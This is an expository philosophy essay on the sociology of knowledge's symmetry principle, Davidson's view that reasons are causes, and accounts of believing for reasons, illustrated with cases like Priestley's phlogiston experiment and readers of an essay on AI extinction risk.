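# Reasons as causes of belief, and whether explanations of belief can cite them symmetrically

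## The symmetry principle and the question it raises about reasons

The symmetry principle is a rule for explaining why people believe what they do. It comes from the strong programme, an approach to the sociology of knowledge that David Bloor and Barry Barnes developed at the University of Edinburgh in the 1970s. The principle requires that the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs, and rational and irrational ones. Philosophers have argued about it ever since, largely because it seems to cast doubt on everyday explanations that say someone believes something because there is good reason to believe it.

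Suppose Anna and Ben read the same essay, whose author argues that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Anna finishes it believing the conclusion and Ben does not. Asked why Anna changed her mind, a friend who admires the essay will probably answer "because the argument is good". People often give explanations like that, and they usually satisfy us. But Ben read the same argument, so its quality cannot fully explain why only Anna was convinced. A friend who thought the essay poor would instead mention the company Anna keeps, or her taste for gloomy predictions. The explanation of Anna's belief therefore seems to change with the explainer's opinion of the essay, which is odd, because what went on in Anna's head does not depend on who is explaining it.

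### Bloor's four tenets

Barnes and Bloor worked in Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit, which the university created to teach science students about science and society. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte 2007), Bloor said that the people there shared scientific habits of mind. Barnes had been a research chemist, their colleague Steven Shapin had been a biologist, and Bloor had moved from mathematics and philosophy to experimental psychology. They wanted to find causes, whereas colleagues trained in the humanities might have looked for meanings.

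They also wanted to explain the content of science, not just how laboratories and scientific societies work. Bloor's book on the programme opens by asking whether sociology can explain "the very content and nature of scientific knowledge" (Ambrogi Alvarez 1996, *Sociological Studies and Philosophical Studies*). Bloor defines "knowledge" as whatever people collectively take to be knowledge, whether or not they are right (quoted in Freedman 2005, *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*).

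The book came out in 1976, and Newton-Smith (1981), in *The Rationality of Science*, reproduces the four tenets that Bloor laid down in it. In plainer words:

1. Causality. An explanation of a belief says what brought the belief about. Social causes will be among the causes, but Bloor expects others to work alongside them.
2. Impartiality. True beliefs need explaining as much as false ones, rational beliefs as much as irrational ones, and successes as much as failures.
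3. Symmetry. The same types of cause explain the beliefs on both sides of these divisions.
4. Reflexivity. The same patterns of explanation apply to sociology. Otherwise sociologists' own beliefs would be a standing counterexample to their theories.

Impartiality and symmetry are easy to confuse. A historian who explains every accepted theory by the evidence for it, and every rejected theory by the vanity of its supporters, is impartial in Bloor's sense because she explains both, but she violates symmetry. Newton-Smith similarly accepts impartiality and rejects symmetry. The view Bloor opposed, which the philosopher Larry Laudan made a rule in 1977, violates both, at least within sociology, because it lets sociologists explain a belief only when its rational merits do not explain it.

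Critics have often taken symmetry to mean that all beliefs are equally valid, but Bloor rejects this reading. He told Briatte that he asks for equal curiosity about true and false beliefs, and he points out that nobody could even state the principle without first dividing beliefs into true and false. He also firmly denies that the strong programme ever implied that evidence does not count when scientists draw their conclusions. His encyclopedia entry, Bloor (1998), *Sociology of knowledge*, treats natural reasoning and sense experience as necessary but not sufficient for scientific knowledge. Newton-Smith found a more radical claim in the early Edinburgh writings, that there is something wrong with the very notions of truth and reasonableness. He objected that sociologists rely on those notions themselves when they argue for their theories. The early texts gave critics some basis for their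 objections, but the symmetry principle does not depend on the radical claim, and Bloor's version is the one worth arguing about.

### Three readings of symmetry

Even then, the phrase "the same types of cause" can carry claims of very different strength.

The mildest reading of symmetry is that every belief, including a well-founded one, has causes. This adds nothing to the principles of causality and impartiality, and hardly anyone in the dispute denies it. Newton-Smith agrees that a perceptual belief has a causal explanation whether it is true or false, and Freedman says that all our beliefs call for some kind of causal explanation.

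Taken literally, the tenet is a stronger claim, which we can call sameness of type, that the same types of cause, whatever they are, explain all beliefs. But Barnes and Bloor never say how to sort causes into types, as Freedman complains. She asks whether a commitment to a standard of good reasoning is the same type of cause as a grudge, or as a mind-altering drug. The answer depends entirely on how finely one sorts. Sameness of type is true but uninformative if "something that happened in the believer's brain" counts as a type, and false if "having worked through a proof" does, because plenty of people believe things they have never seen a proof of. Freedman thinks all these causes are alike only in being ultimately social, which she finds too weak a similarity to be useful. Sameness of type may still be defensible, but a defender has to explain which types matter and why, on grounds other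 than the wish to keep the principle true.

Another reading of the symmetry principle concerns the investigator. Bloor proposed it, under the name of methodological symmetry, in an unpublished 1979 reply to the philosopher Martin Hollis. Investigators will inevitably endorse some of the beliefs they study and not others, Bloor writes, but they may not use those opinions "in deciding what kind of explanation to offer". For instance, they may not look for the causes of beliefs they reject while treating the beliefs they share as self-explanatory. Newton-Smith, who quotes the passage, regards this reading as a retreat from the original tenet.

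A case from the history of optics shows what this rules out. In the early 1800s Thomas Young proposed that light is a wave. Most of his contemporaries kept to particle theories like Newton's, and the wave theory won general acceptance only later. Newton-Smith describes two kinds of explanation for their resistance. Some writers, who find it obvious that Young's theory was already the better one, cite hero-worship of Newton, Young's awkward presentation and an anonymous attack on him in the *Edinburgh Review*. Others try to show that Young's theory really was inferior on the evidence then available, and that people could see this. Either explanation might be correct, but methodological symmetry forbids basing either on one's own view of Young's theory. A historian should ask the same questions about Young's few supporters as about his many opponents, including what evidence they had, what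 they thought of Newton and whether they had read the *Review*.

An investigator who asks the same questions about every belief may well get different answers. A coroner who keeps her opinion of the dead out of her reports will still find that some of them drowned and others took poison. So methodological symmetry does not imply that all beliefs have the same types of cause. But if they do have the same types of cause, methodological symmetry follows, because an investigator's approval of a belief cannot tell her which type to look for. Bloor's 1979 passage contains both ideas. He tells investigators to keep their verdicts out of it, and to use the same theory and the same factors for the beliefs they agree with and the beliefs they don't. One can read this as a rule about where to look or as a prediction about what one will find. The rule seems to me hard to object to, and I suspect that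 most of the disagreement is about the prediction.

### Good reasons and operative reasons

"Because the argument is good" also leaves unclear which of two kinds of reason is meant. A good reason is a consideration that supports a belief, whether or not anyone holds the belief because of it. An operative reason is the consideration for which a person actually holds the belief, and it may be good or bad. In *Believing for Reasons*, Jewell (2015) gives the example of believing during a rainstorm that there was lightning outside, for the reason that it was thundering. The thunder was both a good reason and his operative reason. Philosophers call the link between a belief and its operative reason the basing relation, and they disagree about what it consists in.

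The two kinds of reason can differ. A juror may have heard testimony that proves the defendant's guilt but vote to convict because she dislikes his face. The testimony gives her a good reason to convict, but it isn't why she does. Anna might be in the same position. Perhaps she followed the essay's argument well enough but came to believe the conclusion only because she trusts the author. In that case, "because the argument is good" is a false explanation of her belief, even if the argument is good.

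Explaining a belief therefore differs from justifying it, because an explanation shows why somebody holds the belief, while a justification shows that it deserves acceptance. People overlook the difference because the two usually coincide for their own beliefs. As Newton-Smith observes, someone who wants to explain why he believes Pythagoras's theorem may produce a sound proof and show that he understands it. The difference is clear with other people's beliefs. Newton-Smith imagines a man before Copernicus who believes that there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. To a modern reader, this reason completely fails to justify the belief, but it may be the correct explanation if the man also believes that God made a harmonious world in which humanity and the heavens mirror each other.

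A justification can fail as an explanation too. Newton-Smith accuses Imre Lakatos, who also wanted to explain the history of science by its rationality, of thinking he could explain scientists' choice of a theory just by showing that a modern account of method would recommend it. If the scientists did not share that account, its recommendation does not explain their choice. Lakatos would be assuming that rationality guides people without their noticing it.

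When Anna's friend says that she believes the conclusion because the argument is good, he may mean one or more of three things. He may mean that the argument was her operative reason, which is a claim about Anna. He may mean that the argument supports its conclusion, which is a claim about the argument and would be just as true if Anna had never read it. Or he may mean that the argument persuaded her *because* it supports its conclusion, so that a worse argument would not have changed her mind. A sociologist can grant that the argument persuaded her, and privately think it sound, without breaking any of Bloor's rules. The conflict with those rules arises when the sociologist cites the argument's soundness to explain her belief.

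Methodological symmetry does not settle the matter, because an investigator might judge either Anna's conclusion or how well Anna reasoned from what she already believed. The two verdicts can differ, as they do for the man with his seven planets. Bloor's wording plainly rules out explanations that depend on whether the investigator agrees with the conclusion. It is much less clear whether it also rules out explanations that depend on her assessment of the believer's reasoning.

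### The dilemma

Barnes and Bloor want causal explanations, so they need a view on whether reasons are causes. Both answers look awkward for them.

If reasons are not causes, citing Anna's reasons shows that her belief makes sense but leaves open what produced it. An investigator who cites only causes must then leave out her reasons and explain her belief in the essay's conclusion as though she had never followed the essay. That explanation would omit Anna's own account of why she believes the conclusion, and it would commit the strong programme to neglecting evidence, something Bloor disowns.

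Suppose instead that reasons are causes, as the philosopher Donald Davidson argued about the reasons for actions. The argument can then be one of the causes of Anna's belief. But following a good argument now seems to be a special type of cause, present when people reason well and absent when they reason badly or not at all. If so, sameness of type is false. Worse, an investigator would have to judge the quality of Anna's reasoning before identifying the type of cause.

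Good reasoning does not have to be common to cause this trouble. In *Epilogue*, Nola calls it a "quite weak claim" that some people have good reasons for some of their beliefs, and thinks a stronger claim would require an epidemiological study of how often rational belief occurs. Because the symmetry principle covers all beliefs, the weak claim is nearly enough to refute it. A critic needs one belief that someone holds because the reasons for it are good, and an argument that bad reasoning cannot supply this type of cause.

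According to Freedman, Barnes and Bloor accept that reasons can be causes of belief, so the hard argument for them to answer is the last one, that reasons are a special type of cause. They could reply that causes do not obviously differ in type just because the considerations differ in merit. Suppose Ben rejected the essay's conclusion because he remembered earlier predictions of catastrophe that came to nothing. He too has an operative reason, which may be worse or better than Anna's. A third reader owns shares in an AI company and stopped thinking about the essay because it made him uncomfortable. His case does look different in type from Anna's, but it looks just as different from Ben's, because Anna and Ben both reasoned and he did not. The difference between good and bad reasoning threatens symmetry only if a reason's being good has some effect of its own on what people believe.

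Bloor defends the symmetry principle against his critics in an afterword to the second edition of *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1991), which has a section called "Symmetry Lost and Symmetry Regained". Philosophers who support him include Fehér (1996), who argues in *Bad Arguments Against a Good Case* that Laudan's attempted refutation is fallacious, and Lewens (2005), who argues in *Realism and the strong program* that even a scientific realist can accept strong forms of the principle. Newton-Smith rejects it on the grounds that explaining a belief someone reached by following reason is a different kind of task from explaining one reached by going against it. Freedman would replace it with something weaker. She keeps the demand for causes and accepts that standards of reasoning are social in origin, but she would let investigators treat a person's commitment to those standards as a distinct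 kind of cause, which sometimes decides what that person believes.

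## Davidson's argument that reasons are causes, and its extension to belief

In the 1950s most philosophers of action thought that reasons are not causes. Many of them had learned from Ludwig Wittgenstein that giving a person's reasons makes sense of what he did, and that looking for causes is a separate job for natural scientists. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, gives the example of Gilbert, who knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude. Even in this plain case, the orthodox view was that Gilbert's decision explained his kneeling but did not cause it. Donald Davidson attacked this view in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", so successfully that many philosophers now find it obvious that reasons are causes.

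### Having a reason and acting on it

The essay is the first in Davidson's collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). It is about explanations that give the agent's own reason for acting. Davidson calls these "rationalizations", without implying, as the word usually does, that the reason is a pretext.

Davidson thinks that the reason for which someone acts always has two parts: a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, which he calls a pro attitude, and a belief that the action is of that kind. He calls the pair the primary reason. For example, a man pulling up weeds may want a beautiful lawn and believe that weeding will help him get one. People usually mention only one part because the other is obvious. Pro attitudes include moral convictions, social conventions and whims, and the agent need not think the action worth doing. Davidson imagines a man with a lifelong yen to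 drink a can of paint, who finally does so without ever believing it a good idea.

A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He counts this as one action with four descriptions. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though flipping the switch *was* alerting the prowler. So for Davidson, a primary reason for an action under a given description consists of a pro attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that the action, under that description, has that property.

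Explanations of this kind therefore depend on how the agent saw things. If you step on someone's toes because you believe he stepped on yours, Davidson says, your belief explains your action whether it is true or false. In a later essay he mentions people who start a war to end all wars. We learn something about their reasons from this, even if we know that the war will not end all wars. Explanations of action thus already have a certain symmetry, since true and false beliefs explain what people do in the same way, whether or not the explainer shares them. Davidson grants that a primary reason always justifies the action a little, but only in the sense that there was something to be said for it from the agent's point of view.

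An opponent could accept all of this and still hold that a reason explains an action simply by showing what made it look worth doing, without causing it. Davidson replies that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the example of a woman who turns on the television. Her favourite programme is on, but she is also lonely and wants company. Either reason would make her action sensible, yet she may have turned the television on because she was lonely and not because of the programme. How well each reason fits the action cannot settle which one she acted on, since both fit. Davidson's answer is that her loneliness caused the action and her interest in the programme did not. He makes the same point with another example: a man exercised, and he wanted to lose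 weight and thought exercise would do it. To replace the first "and" with "because", we have to add that the wanting and the thinking caused him to exercise.

His opponents had a different account of the "because". A. I. Melden discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. He held that the driver's intention explains the movement by letting us redescribe it as signalling, which places it among the rules and practices of the road. Davidson agrees that reasons let us redescribe actions, but he denies that this is enough to explain them. The driver may be approaching a turn and know that he should signal and how to do it, but raise his arm to wave at a friend. So we can know that he had a reason to signal and that he raised his arm without knowing whether he raised it for that reason.

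Speaks (2004), in his notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, describes this main argument as claiming that there is no real alternative to causation. That seems right, and it makes the argument more a challenge than a proof. Anyone who can distinguish the lonely viewer's actual reason from her idle one without mentioning causes will have met the challenge.

### Logic, laws and self-knowledge

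Davidson also had to show that nothing rules out reasons as causes. Melden had argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that a reason is not logically distinct from the action it explains. A desire to turn on the light, for example, seems by its nature to be something that leads people to turn on lights. Davidson thinks this argument confuses events with our descriptions of them. If A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B", and then it is a truth of logic that the cause of B caused B. Our choice of words makes that statement trivial, but A and B are still two events, and A still caused B. In any case, the logical tie between desires and actions is loose. We might define solubility by the single test of whether a thing dissolves, but we cannot define a desire by the actions it explains, because a desire is also evident in feelings and in other behaviour.

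A harder objection is that explanations by reasons seem to involve no laws, and so apparently no causes. Following David Hume, philosophers expected a regularity behind every causal connection. But the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré pointed out that if someone does something because another person threatened him, it doesn't follow that he would do it again in the same circumstances.

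Davidson rejects the reply that there are rough laws about reasons, which psychologists might make more precise. What we later call *the* reason for an action was often one consideration among many at the time, and to predict the action we would need a way to weigh them all against each other. He argues instead that we can know what caused an event without knowing any law that would have predicted it. Someone who sees a rock break a window knows that the rock broke it, though she probably couldn't say which blows will break which windows. A causal statement implies that there is a law covering the two events under *some* description, which may be very different from the one we used. Suppose a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported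 on page 13, and Davidson thinks it only slightly less ridiculous to look for one connecting hurricanes with catastrophes. By the same reasoning, a historian could say that an essay caused Anna's belief without knowing any law about essays, whatever one thinks of the demand for social laws of belief.

Other critics objected that people usually know their own reasons without observing themselves or collecting evidence, which is not how anyone normally discovers a cause. Davidson sees no conflict, and points out that people are sometimes wrong about their reasons. A man who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which motive made him do it. The causal view makes this easy to understand, since the man is mistaken about what caused his action. Psychologists have since studied mistakes of this sort in experiments.

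Finally, Melden worried that causes would make the agent a helpless victim of whatever happens in him. But the causes Davidson has in mind are the agent's own beliefs and desires, so they are not an outside force acting on him. The same applies to belief. We can say that an argument caused Anna to change her mind without denying that she thought it through.

### Anomalous monism

Davidson's reply about laws left a puzzle, which he took up in "Mental Events" (1970). He accepts three claims that seem to conflict:

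1. Some mental events interact causally with physical events. If someone sank the *Bismarck*, for instance, then perceptions, calculations and decisions played a causal role in the sinking.
2. Where one event causes another, there is a strict law that covers them.
3. There are no strict laws with which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

The first two claims seem to imply that there are strict laws about mental events, which the third denies. Davidson resolves the conflict by holding that each mental event is also a physical event. Anna's becoming convinced is a single event, which we can describe in terms of beliefs or, if we knew enough, in terms of neurons. Causation holds between events however we describe them, but laws apply to events only under particular descriptions. So a strict law may connect Anna's reading with her new belief when we describe both in physical terms,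 although no strict law connects them as a reading and a belief. Davidson calls this position anomalous monism. It is a monism because all events are physical, and it is anomalous because no strict laws apply to events under their mental descriptions.

Davidson's argument against strict psychological laws starts from how we find out what people believe. Suppose we try to define a man's belief that there is life on Mars without using any mental terms, by saying that he answers "Yes" when asked. His answer shows what he believes only if he noticed the question, understands English and meant to answer, and each repair to the definition brings in another mental term. We cannot assign beliefs one at a time. We look for a whole pattern of beliefs and desires that makes the person reasonably consistent and mostly right by our own standards, and we revise the pattern as we learn more about him. Physicists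 also rely on general assumptions, such as that if one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. But their assumptions do not include a standard of rationality for the things they describe. Because mental descriptions depend on such a standard and physical descriptions do not, Davidson thinks that we could never have good grounds for treating a generalisation that connects the two as more than roughly true.

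If Davidson is right, an investigator cannot discover what Anna believes without some view of what it would be reasonable for her to believe. This does not obviously violate methodological symmetry, because the investigator has to interpret Ben just as generously, and because she interprets them both before choosing an explanation. But even an investigator who wants to keep her own verdicts out of her explanations needs some standards of reasonableness to do her work.

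Critics have a more damaging complaint, which the PhilPapers summary of *anomalous monism* lists among the most popular. They say that Davidson's view makes mental events causally impotent. If the strict laws involve only physical properties, then the fact that a cause was also a thought seems to make no difference to its effect, just as the page on which the *Times* reported a hurricane makes no difference to the damage. Davidson can answer that events cause other events however we describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* emphasises that explanation depends on how we describe events, while causation does not. Jack's walking into a room may be the same event as his stomping into it, and may wake Jill, but only the stomping explains why she woke. But people who cite a good argument want an explanation. They think that Anna came to believe the conclusion because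 of what the argument was like. Even if following the argument caused her belief, it takes a further step to show that the argument's quality had anything to do with it.

### Causation "in the right way"

Davidson knew from the start that a reason can cause an action without the agent acting for that reason, and ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", he gave the standard example. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that he loosens his hold. He has a primary reason for loosening it, and that reason causes him to do so, but he does not do it *for* that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call such a path from reason to movement a deviant causal chain.

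Sometimes the causal chain goes wrong outside the agent. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at somebody and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that the events must roughly follow the agent's plan, and the gunman hadn't planned a stampede. Davidson is unsure whether this deals with the pig case, but it doesn't help with the climber, who is unnerved before he has decided to do anything. We could require that the want and the belief first cause him to want to loosen his hold, but that new want might also operate by unnerving him. Or we could require that they cause the action through a course of practical reasoning, but then we need to say how the steps of the reasoning must cause one another, which raises the same problem. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes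 to cause an action.

Blake-Turner (2021), in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, describes a more recent attempt to solve the problem of deviant chains by appealing to dispositions. A fragile vase that shatters when it hits the floor normally manifests its fragility. But suppose a demon, who hates it when fragile things hit hard surfaces, zaps the vase with a ray at the moment of impact. The vase still shatters, but not as a manifestation of its fragility. Similarly, one could say that the climber loosens his hold without manifesting any disposition to treat the weight and danger as a reason. The comparison is helpful, but Blake-Turner points out that we may need to solve the problem of deviant chains before we can tell a disposition's manifestation from an effect that merely looks like one.

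Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as that of his opponents. To some extent it does. But the climber example shows only that causation by a reason is not sufficient for acting on it, and Davidson's main argument was that causation is necessary. The lonely viewer's case is still just as hard to explain without causes. The gap matters because, if we can describe the right kind of causation only by saying that the person responded to the reason *as a reason*, then explanations by reasons contain something that explanations by fright or a blow to the head do not.

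### Accounts without causes

Blake-Turner names Jonathan Dancy, Michael Thompson and Scott Sehon among recent dissenters from Davidson's view. Blake-Turner also cites Sehon and Guido Löhrer's 2016 direct answer to Davidson's challenge.

Some of the dissenters, including Sehon, favour a teleological account, which explains an action by the goal at which the agent directed it. The lonely viewer turned on the television to have company, not to watch the programme. We can identify her goal by asking what she would have done in other circumstances. She would still have turned the television on if the channel had cancelled the programme, but she would have left it off if a friend had called round. On a teleological account, these facts show what her behaviour aimed at and need not show what produced it. The account can therefore distinguish her actual reason from her idle one, apparently without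 appealing to causes.

A causalist will ask why those conditional facts hold. The natural explanation is that her loneliness produced the action and her interest in the programme did not. If so, the teleological account depends on an unstated causal connection. Its defenders can answer that an action's being directed at a goal is a basic fact that nothing further explains. Davidson can't easily object to their treating it as basic, since he too leaves the crucial relation unanalysed.

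Causalists have a better argument, which starts from how often people do what they have reason to do. Thirsty people, for example, go to the tap. Their movements also have physical causes in their nerves and muscles. If their desires and beliefs were not among the causes of their movements, it would be an incredible coincidence that the physical causes so regularly produced the movements they had reason to make.

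The non-causalist can borrow a reply from "Mental Events", but it doesn't go far enough. The reply is that we ascribe beliefs and desires to a creature only if its behaviour is mostly reasonable in the light of them, so it is no coincidence that the creatures to which we ascribe them are mostly reasonable. By definition, everyone who wins a lottery holds a winning ticket, but if a whole street won we would want to know how it happened. In the same way, we want to know why so many human bodies keep moving in ways that their owners' beliefs and desires make reasonable. The causalist can say that those beliefs and desires cause the movements. This makes the causal view a good deal more plausible, though it doesn't refute every non-causal theory. The argument applies to bad reasons as well as good ones, because a thirsty man who wrongly believes that there is water in the wardrobe will go to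 the wardrobe.

### From action to belief

Davidson's essay is about action, and the dispute over symmetry is about belief, so his argument needs adapting. People do not normally come to believe things because they want to believe them, so a reason for belief needs no pro attitude. If Anna reasoned her way to the essay's conclusion, her operative reason was what she took the essay to have established. People also do not normally decide to believe something the way they decide to turn on a light. But the distinction between having a reason and being moved by it applies to belief as well as action. Davidson notes that people may fail to act on reasons they have, just as they may fail to draw a conclusion that their beliefs entail.

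The juror who votes to convict because she dislikes the defendant's face is an example of this gap. Turri compares a similar juror with a colleague in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*. Miss Knowit and Miss Not both have good evidence that Mr Mansour is guilty. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. We can add that Miss Not is prejudiced against people who look like him and made up her mind when he walked in, though she would cite the testimony if the foreman asked for her reasons.

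The two jurors have the same evidence and reach the same verdict, but only Miss Knowit's belief is based on the evidence. Most philosophers who have analysed the basing relation say that it is causal. On their view, the evidence caused Miss Knowit's belief, or at least sustains it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares a sustaining cause to the rope that holds up a hanging plant. A belief can stay the same while the reasons sustaining it change. If Miss Not lost her prejudice during the deliberations but went on thinking Mansour guilty, now because of the fingerprints, her belief would have a new basis.

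This is Davidson's argument applied to belief. Blake-Turner applies it explicitly and knew of nobody who had done so before. He did find a similar argument by A. M. MacIver from 1958, five years before Davidson's essay. MacIver argued that we need causation to distinguish the real, disreputable basis of someone's belief from the good reason he offers when challenged.

The main rival is the doxastic account, on which a belief's basis depends on what the believer thinks about her reasons. Kieran Setiya accepts that acting for a reason involves causation, but he holds that believing something on the basis of some evidence is just believing it and also believing that the evidence supports it. Miss Not's case is a problem for this view. She could easily see that the testimony points to Mansour's guilt, and Setiya's account would then imply that her belief rests on the testimony after all. Blake-Turner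 makes the same objection with a more ordinary example. Chun remembers driving a long way yesterday and believes it for that reason. Today Chun notices that the fuel gauge reads half full and takes this to be further evidence of the long drive. It would perhaps be irrational for Chun's belief not to rest on the gauge at all, but it is surely possible, and Setiya's account rules it out.

Opponents of the causal account cite a case that Keith Lehrer published in 1971. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer has complete faith in fortune-telling cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the client's innocence, and he sees that it does. But he badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found,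 and against this wish only the cards, not the reasoning, can convince him. Lehrer thought that the reasoning nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge, so a belief can rest on a reason that does not cause it. Others disagree, including Alvin Goldman, who replied that if the lawyer really believes in his client's innocence solely because of the cards, he does not know it.

How we explain the lawyer's belief doesn't much depend on what he knows, which philosophers may never agree about. Even if the reasoning entitles him to his belief, it does not explain why he has it. He would go on believing in his client's innocence without the proof, but not without the cards. A sociologist explaining his belief would therefore have to mention the cards. So one could accept a doxastic account of when a belief is justified and still need a causal account of why people hold the beliefs they do.

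Bondy (2017) outlines another alternative in *Epistemic basing relation*, a dispositional theory on which, roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise or abandon the belief on losing the reason. This gives the right answer about the jurors. If the witnesses turned out to be liars and the fingerprints a laboratory error, Miss Knowit would reconsider and Miss Not would not. The dispositional theory is also quite close to some causal theories. Kevin McCain, for instance, relies on an account of causation on which one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. On both views, the test is whether the reason is a difference-maker, meaning that changing it, with everything else held fixed, would change whether the person holds the belief.

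The test would fail for a third juror who believed Mansour guilty because of the evidence, but whose dormant prejudice would sustain her belief if the evidence were discredited. The evidence is her operative reason, but removing it would not change her mind. McCain allows for this by setting redundant causes aside when he asks what an intervention would do, though in practice it can be very hard to find out which causes are redundant.

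Deviant causal chains occur with beliefs as well. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, forms the belief that he sees her, and is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but it was not his reason for it. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ru Ye handles such cases by combining the causal and doxastic accounts. In her theory, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that it supports the belief. The man doesn't believe that seeing Sylvia is evidence that his leg hurts, so he doesn't meet this condition. Critics of doxastic accounts object that small children seem to believe things for reasons without having any opinions about evidence. Ye replies that a simple awareness of the support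 is enough, and that this awareness need not involve the concept of evidence.

Ye requires that the person *take* the reason to support the belief, and people are often wrong about this. The other accounts of basing also allow for such mistakes. If Miss Not thinks men who look like Mansour are usually criminals, she too has an operative reason. It is a terrible reason, but it can cause her belief in the same way that the fingerprints cause Miss Knowit's.

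Good and bad reasoning can even start from the same good reasons. Turri describes two other jurors, who both know that Mansour had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses saw him at the scene and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. One infers that he is very probably guilty. The other reaches the same conclusion, but she accepts that these facts make his guilt probable only because she read it in her tea leaves. Both beliefs rest on excellent evidence, but the second juror's belief is unjustified because of how she used that evidence.

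Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan conclude from such cases that a person believes something for a good reason only if the belief depends on the fact that the reason is good. It isn't enough that the reason happens to be good. In an example that Blake-Turner adapts from them, Folami knows that if Ebele has carpooled to work, then Ebele's car is in the driveway. Folami sees the car there and concludes that Ebele has carpooled. The car may be good evidence of this, but Folami reached the conclusion by a fallacy, and would have reasoned the same way on a Saturday, when the car would be no evidence at all. J. J. Cunningham replies that it would be enough to require that the person not rely on a faulty rule of inference.

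If Lord and Sylvan are right, people who reason well stand in a relation to their reasons that people who reason badly do not. This is the most promising material here for a critic of symmetry, but it doesn't yet refute symmetry. Lord and Sylvan want to know when a believer deserves credit, and Folami may deserve less credit than a better reasoner even if their beliefs have the same type of cause. Davidson distinguished the merit of a reason from its causal strength. He explained how people can act against their own better judgement by arguing that the causally strongest reason need not be the one the agent thinks best. So one can accept, for Davidson's reasons, that reasons cause beliefs, and still have no grounds for thinking that good reasons cause them differently from bad ones.

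## How Barnes and Bloor fit reasons into causal explanation

Barnes and Bloor accept that reasons can cause beliefs, so a sociologist of the Edinburgh school may say that Anna believes the essay's conclusion because of the argument she read. He also wants to know why that argument convinced her, and he expects the answer to include things she learned from other people.

### Priestley's red lead

*Knowledge and Social Imagery* gives a good example of how the parts of such an explanation fit together. In the 1780s the chemist Joseph Priestley used a burning lens to heat red lead in a vessel of "inflammable air" that stood over water. The red lead turned into metallic lead, and the water rose inside the vessel, so some of the gas had gone. Priestley believed that a metal is a compound of a powder, such as red lead, with phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly give off. He also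 took inflammable air to be phlogiston, so he concluded that the powder had absorbed phlogiston and become a metal. A modern chemist would say that the gas was hydrogen, which combined with oxygen from the red lead to form water. Priestley missed the new water because the vessel already stood over water.

Priestley was wrong, but he plainly had reasons. On the Edinburgh account, several kinds of cause together made his conclusion believable to him.

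Priestley had an ordinary human capacity to reason, which Barnes named in his 1976 paper "Natural Rationality". People everywhere generalise from past cases, expect similar things to behave in similar ways, and notice when an expectation fails. Bloor distinguishes natural rationality from normative rationality, which consists of the patterns of inference that a community approves of. Psychologists can study natural rationality in anyone, while the approved patterns may vary between communities. Priestley's inference from the vanished gas and the new metal was normal natural reasoning, and so were the inferences of Antoine Lavoisier, who rejected phlogiston and explained burning by oxygen. If the two men shared basic dispositions, those dispositions help to explain what each believed but cannot explain why they disagreed.

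Priestley also saw the water rise. Some sociologists of science, such as Harry Collins, leave such experiences out of their explanations. Collins recommends treating the natural world as though it did not affect our perception of it, but only as a rule of method, and he does not deny that there is a world. Bloor told Briatte that he disagrees with Collins about idealism, a separate issue from relativism, and that critics often mistakenly attribute Collins's position to Edinburgh. For Bloor, the gas and the lead did act on Priestley. But they would have acted on Lavoisier in the same way, so experience doesn't explain why Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed either, unless they observed different things. Bloor makes the same point elsewhere about two physicists and the electron.

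Priestley had inherited the concept of phlogiston from earlier chemists, and Lavoisier had given it up. Barnes and Bloor think that people have more freedom in applying inherited concepts than we usually suppose. Every new object resembles the old ones in some respects and differs in others, so the past uses of a word never settle whether it applies to the next case. People have to judge which similarities matter, and they learn how from each other. Barnes and Bloor call this view finitism. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Ralph Bulmer, who found that the Karam people of New Guinea have a word that covers most birds and bats, but not the cassowary, a large flightless bird. A Karam hunter and a zoologist can look at the same cassowary, reason equally well, and disagree about whether it belongs in the same category as parrots.

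Communities also teach local norms of good reasoning. Lavoisier attached great importance to weighing things. Metals get heavier when they burn, which is hard to explain if they are losing phlogiston. Chemists who believed in phlogiston knew about the gain, but many did not think it decisive. We can explain why the same fact influenced Lavoisier more only if we know what each side expected a good chemical theory to explain.

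Together, these causes make a belief credible, meaning that particular people find it believable. The Edinburgh account works best for groups. Bloor's interest in collective belief makes sense for a sociologist, but it means that the account often explains little about why one member of a group followed an argument and another, with the same training, did not. If Anna and Ben went to the same schools and have the same friends, their shared culture will not explain why only Anna was convinced.

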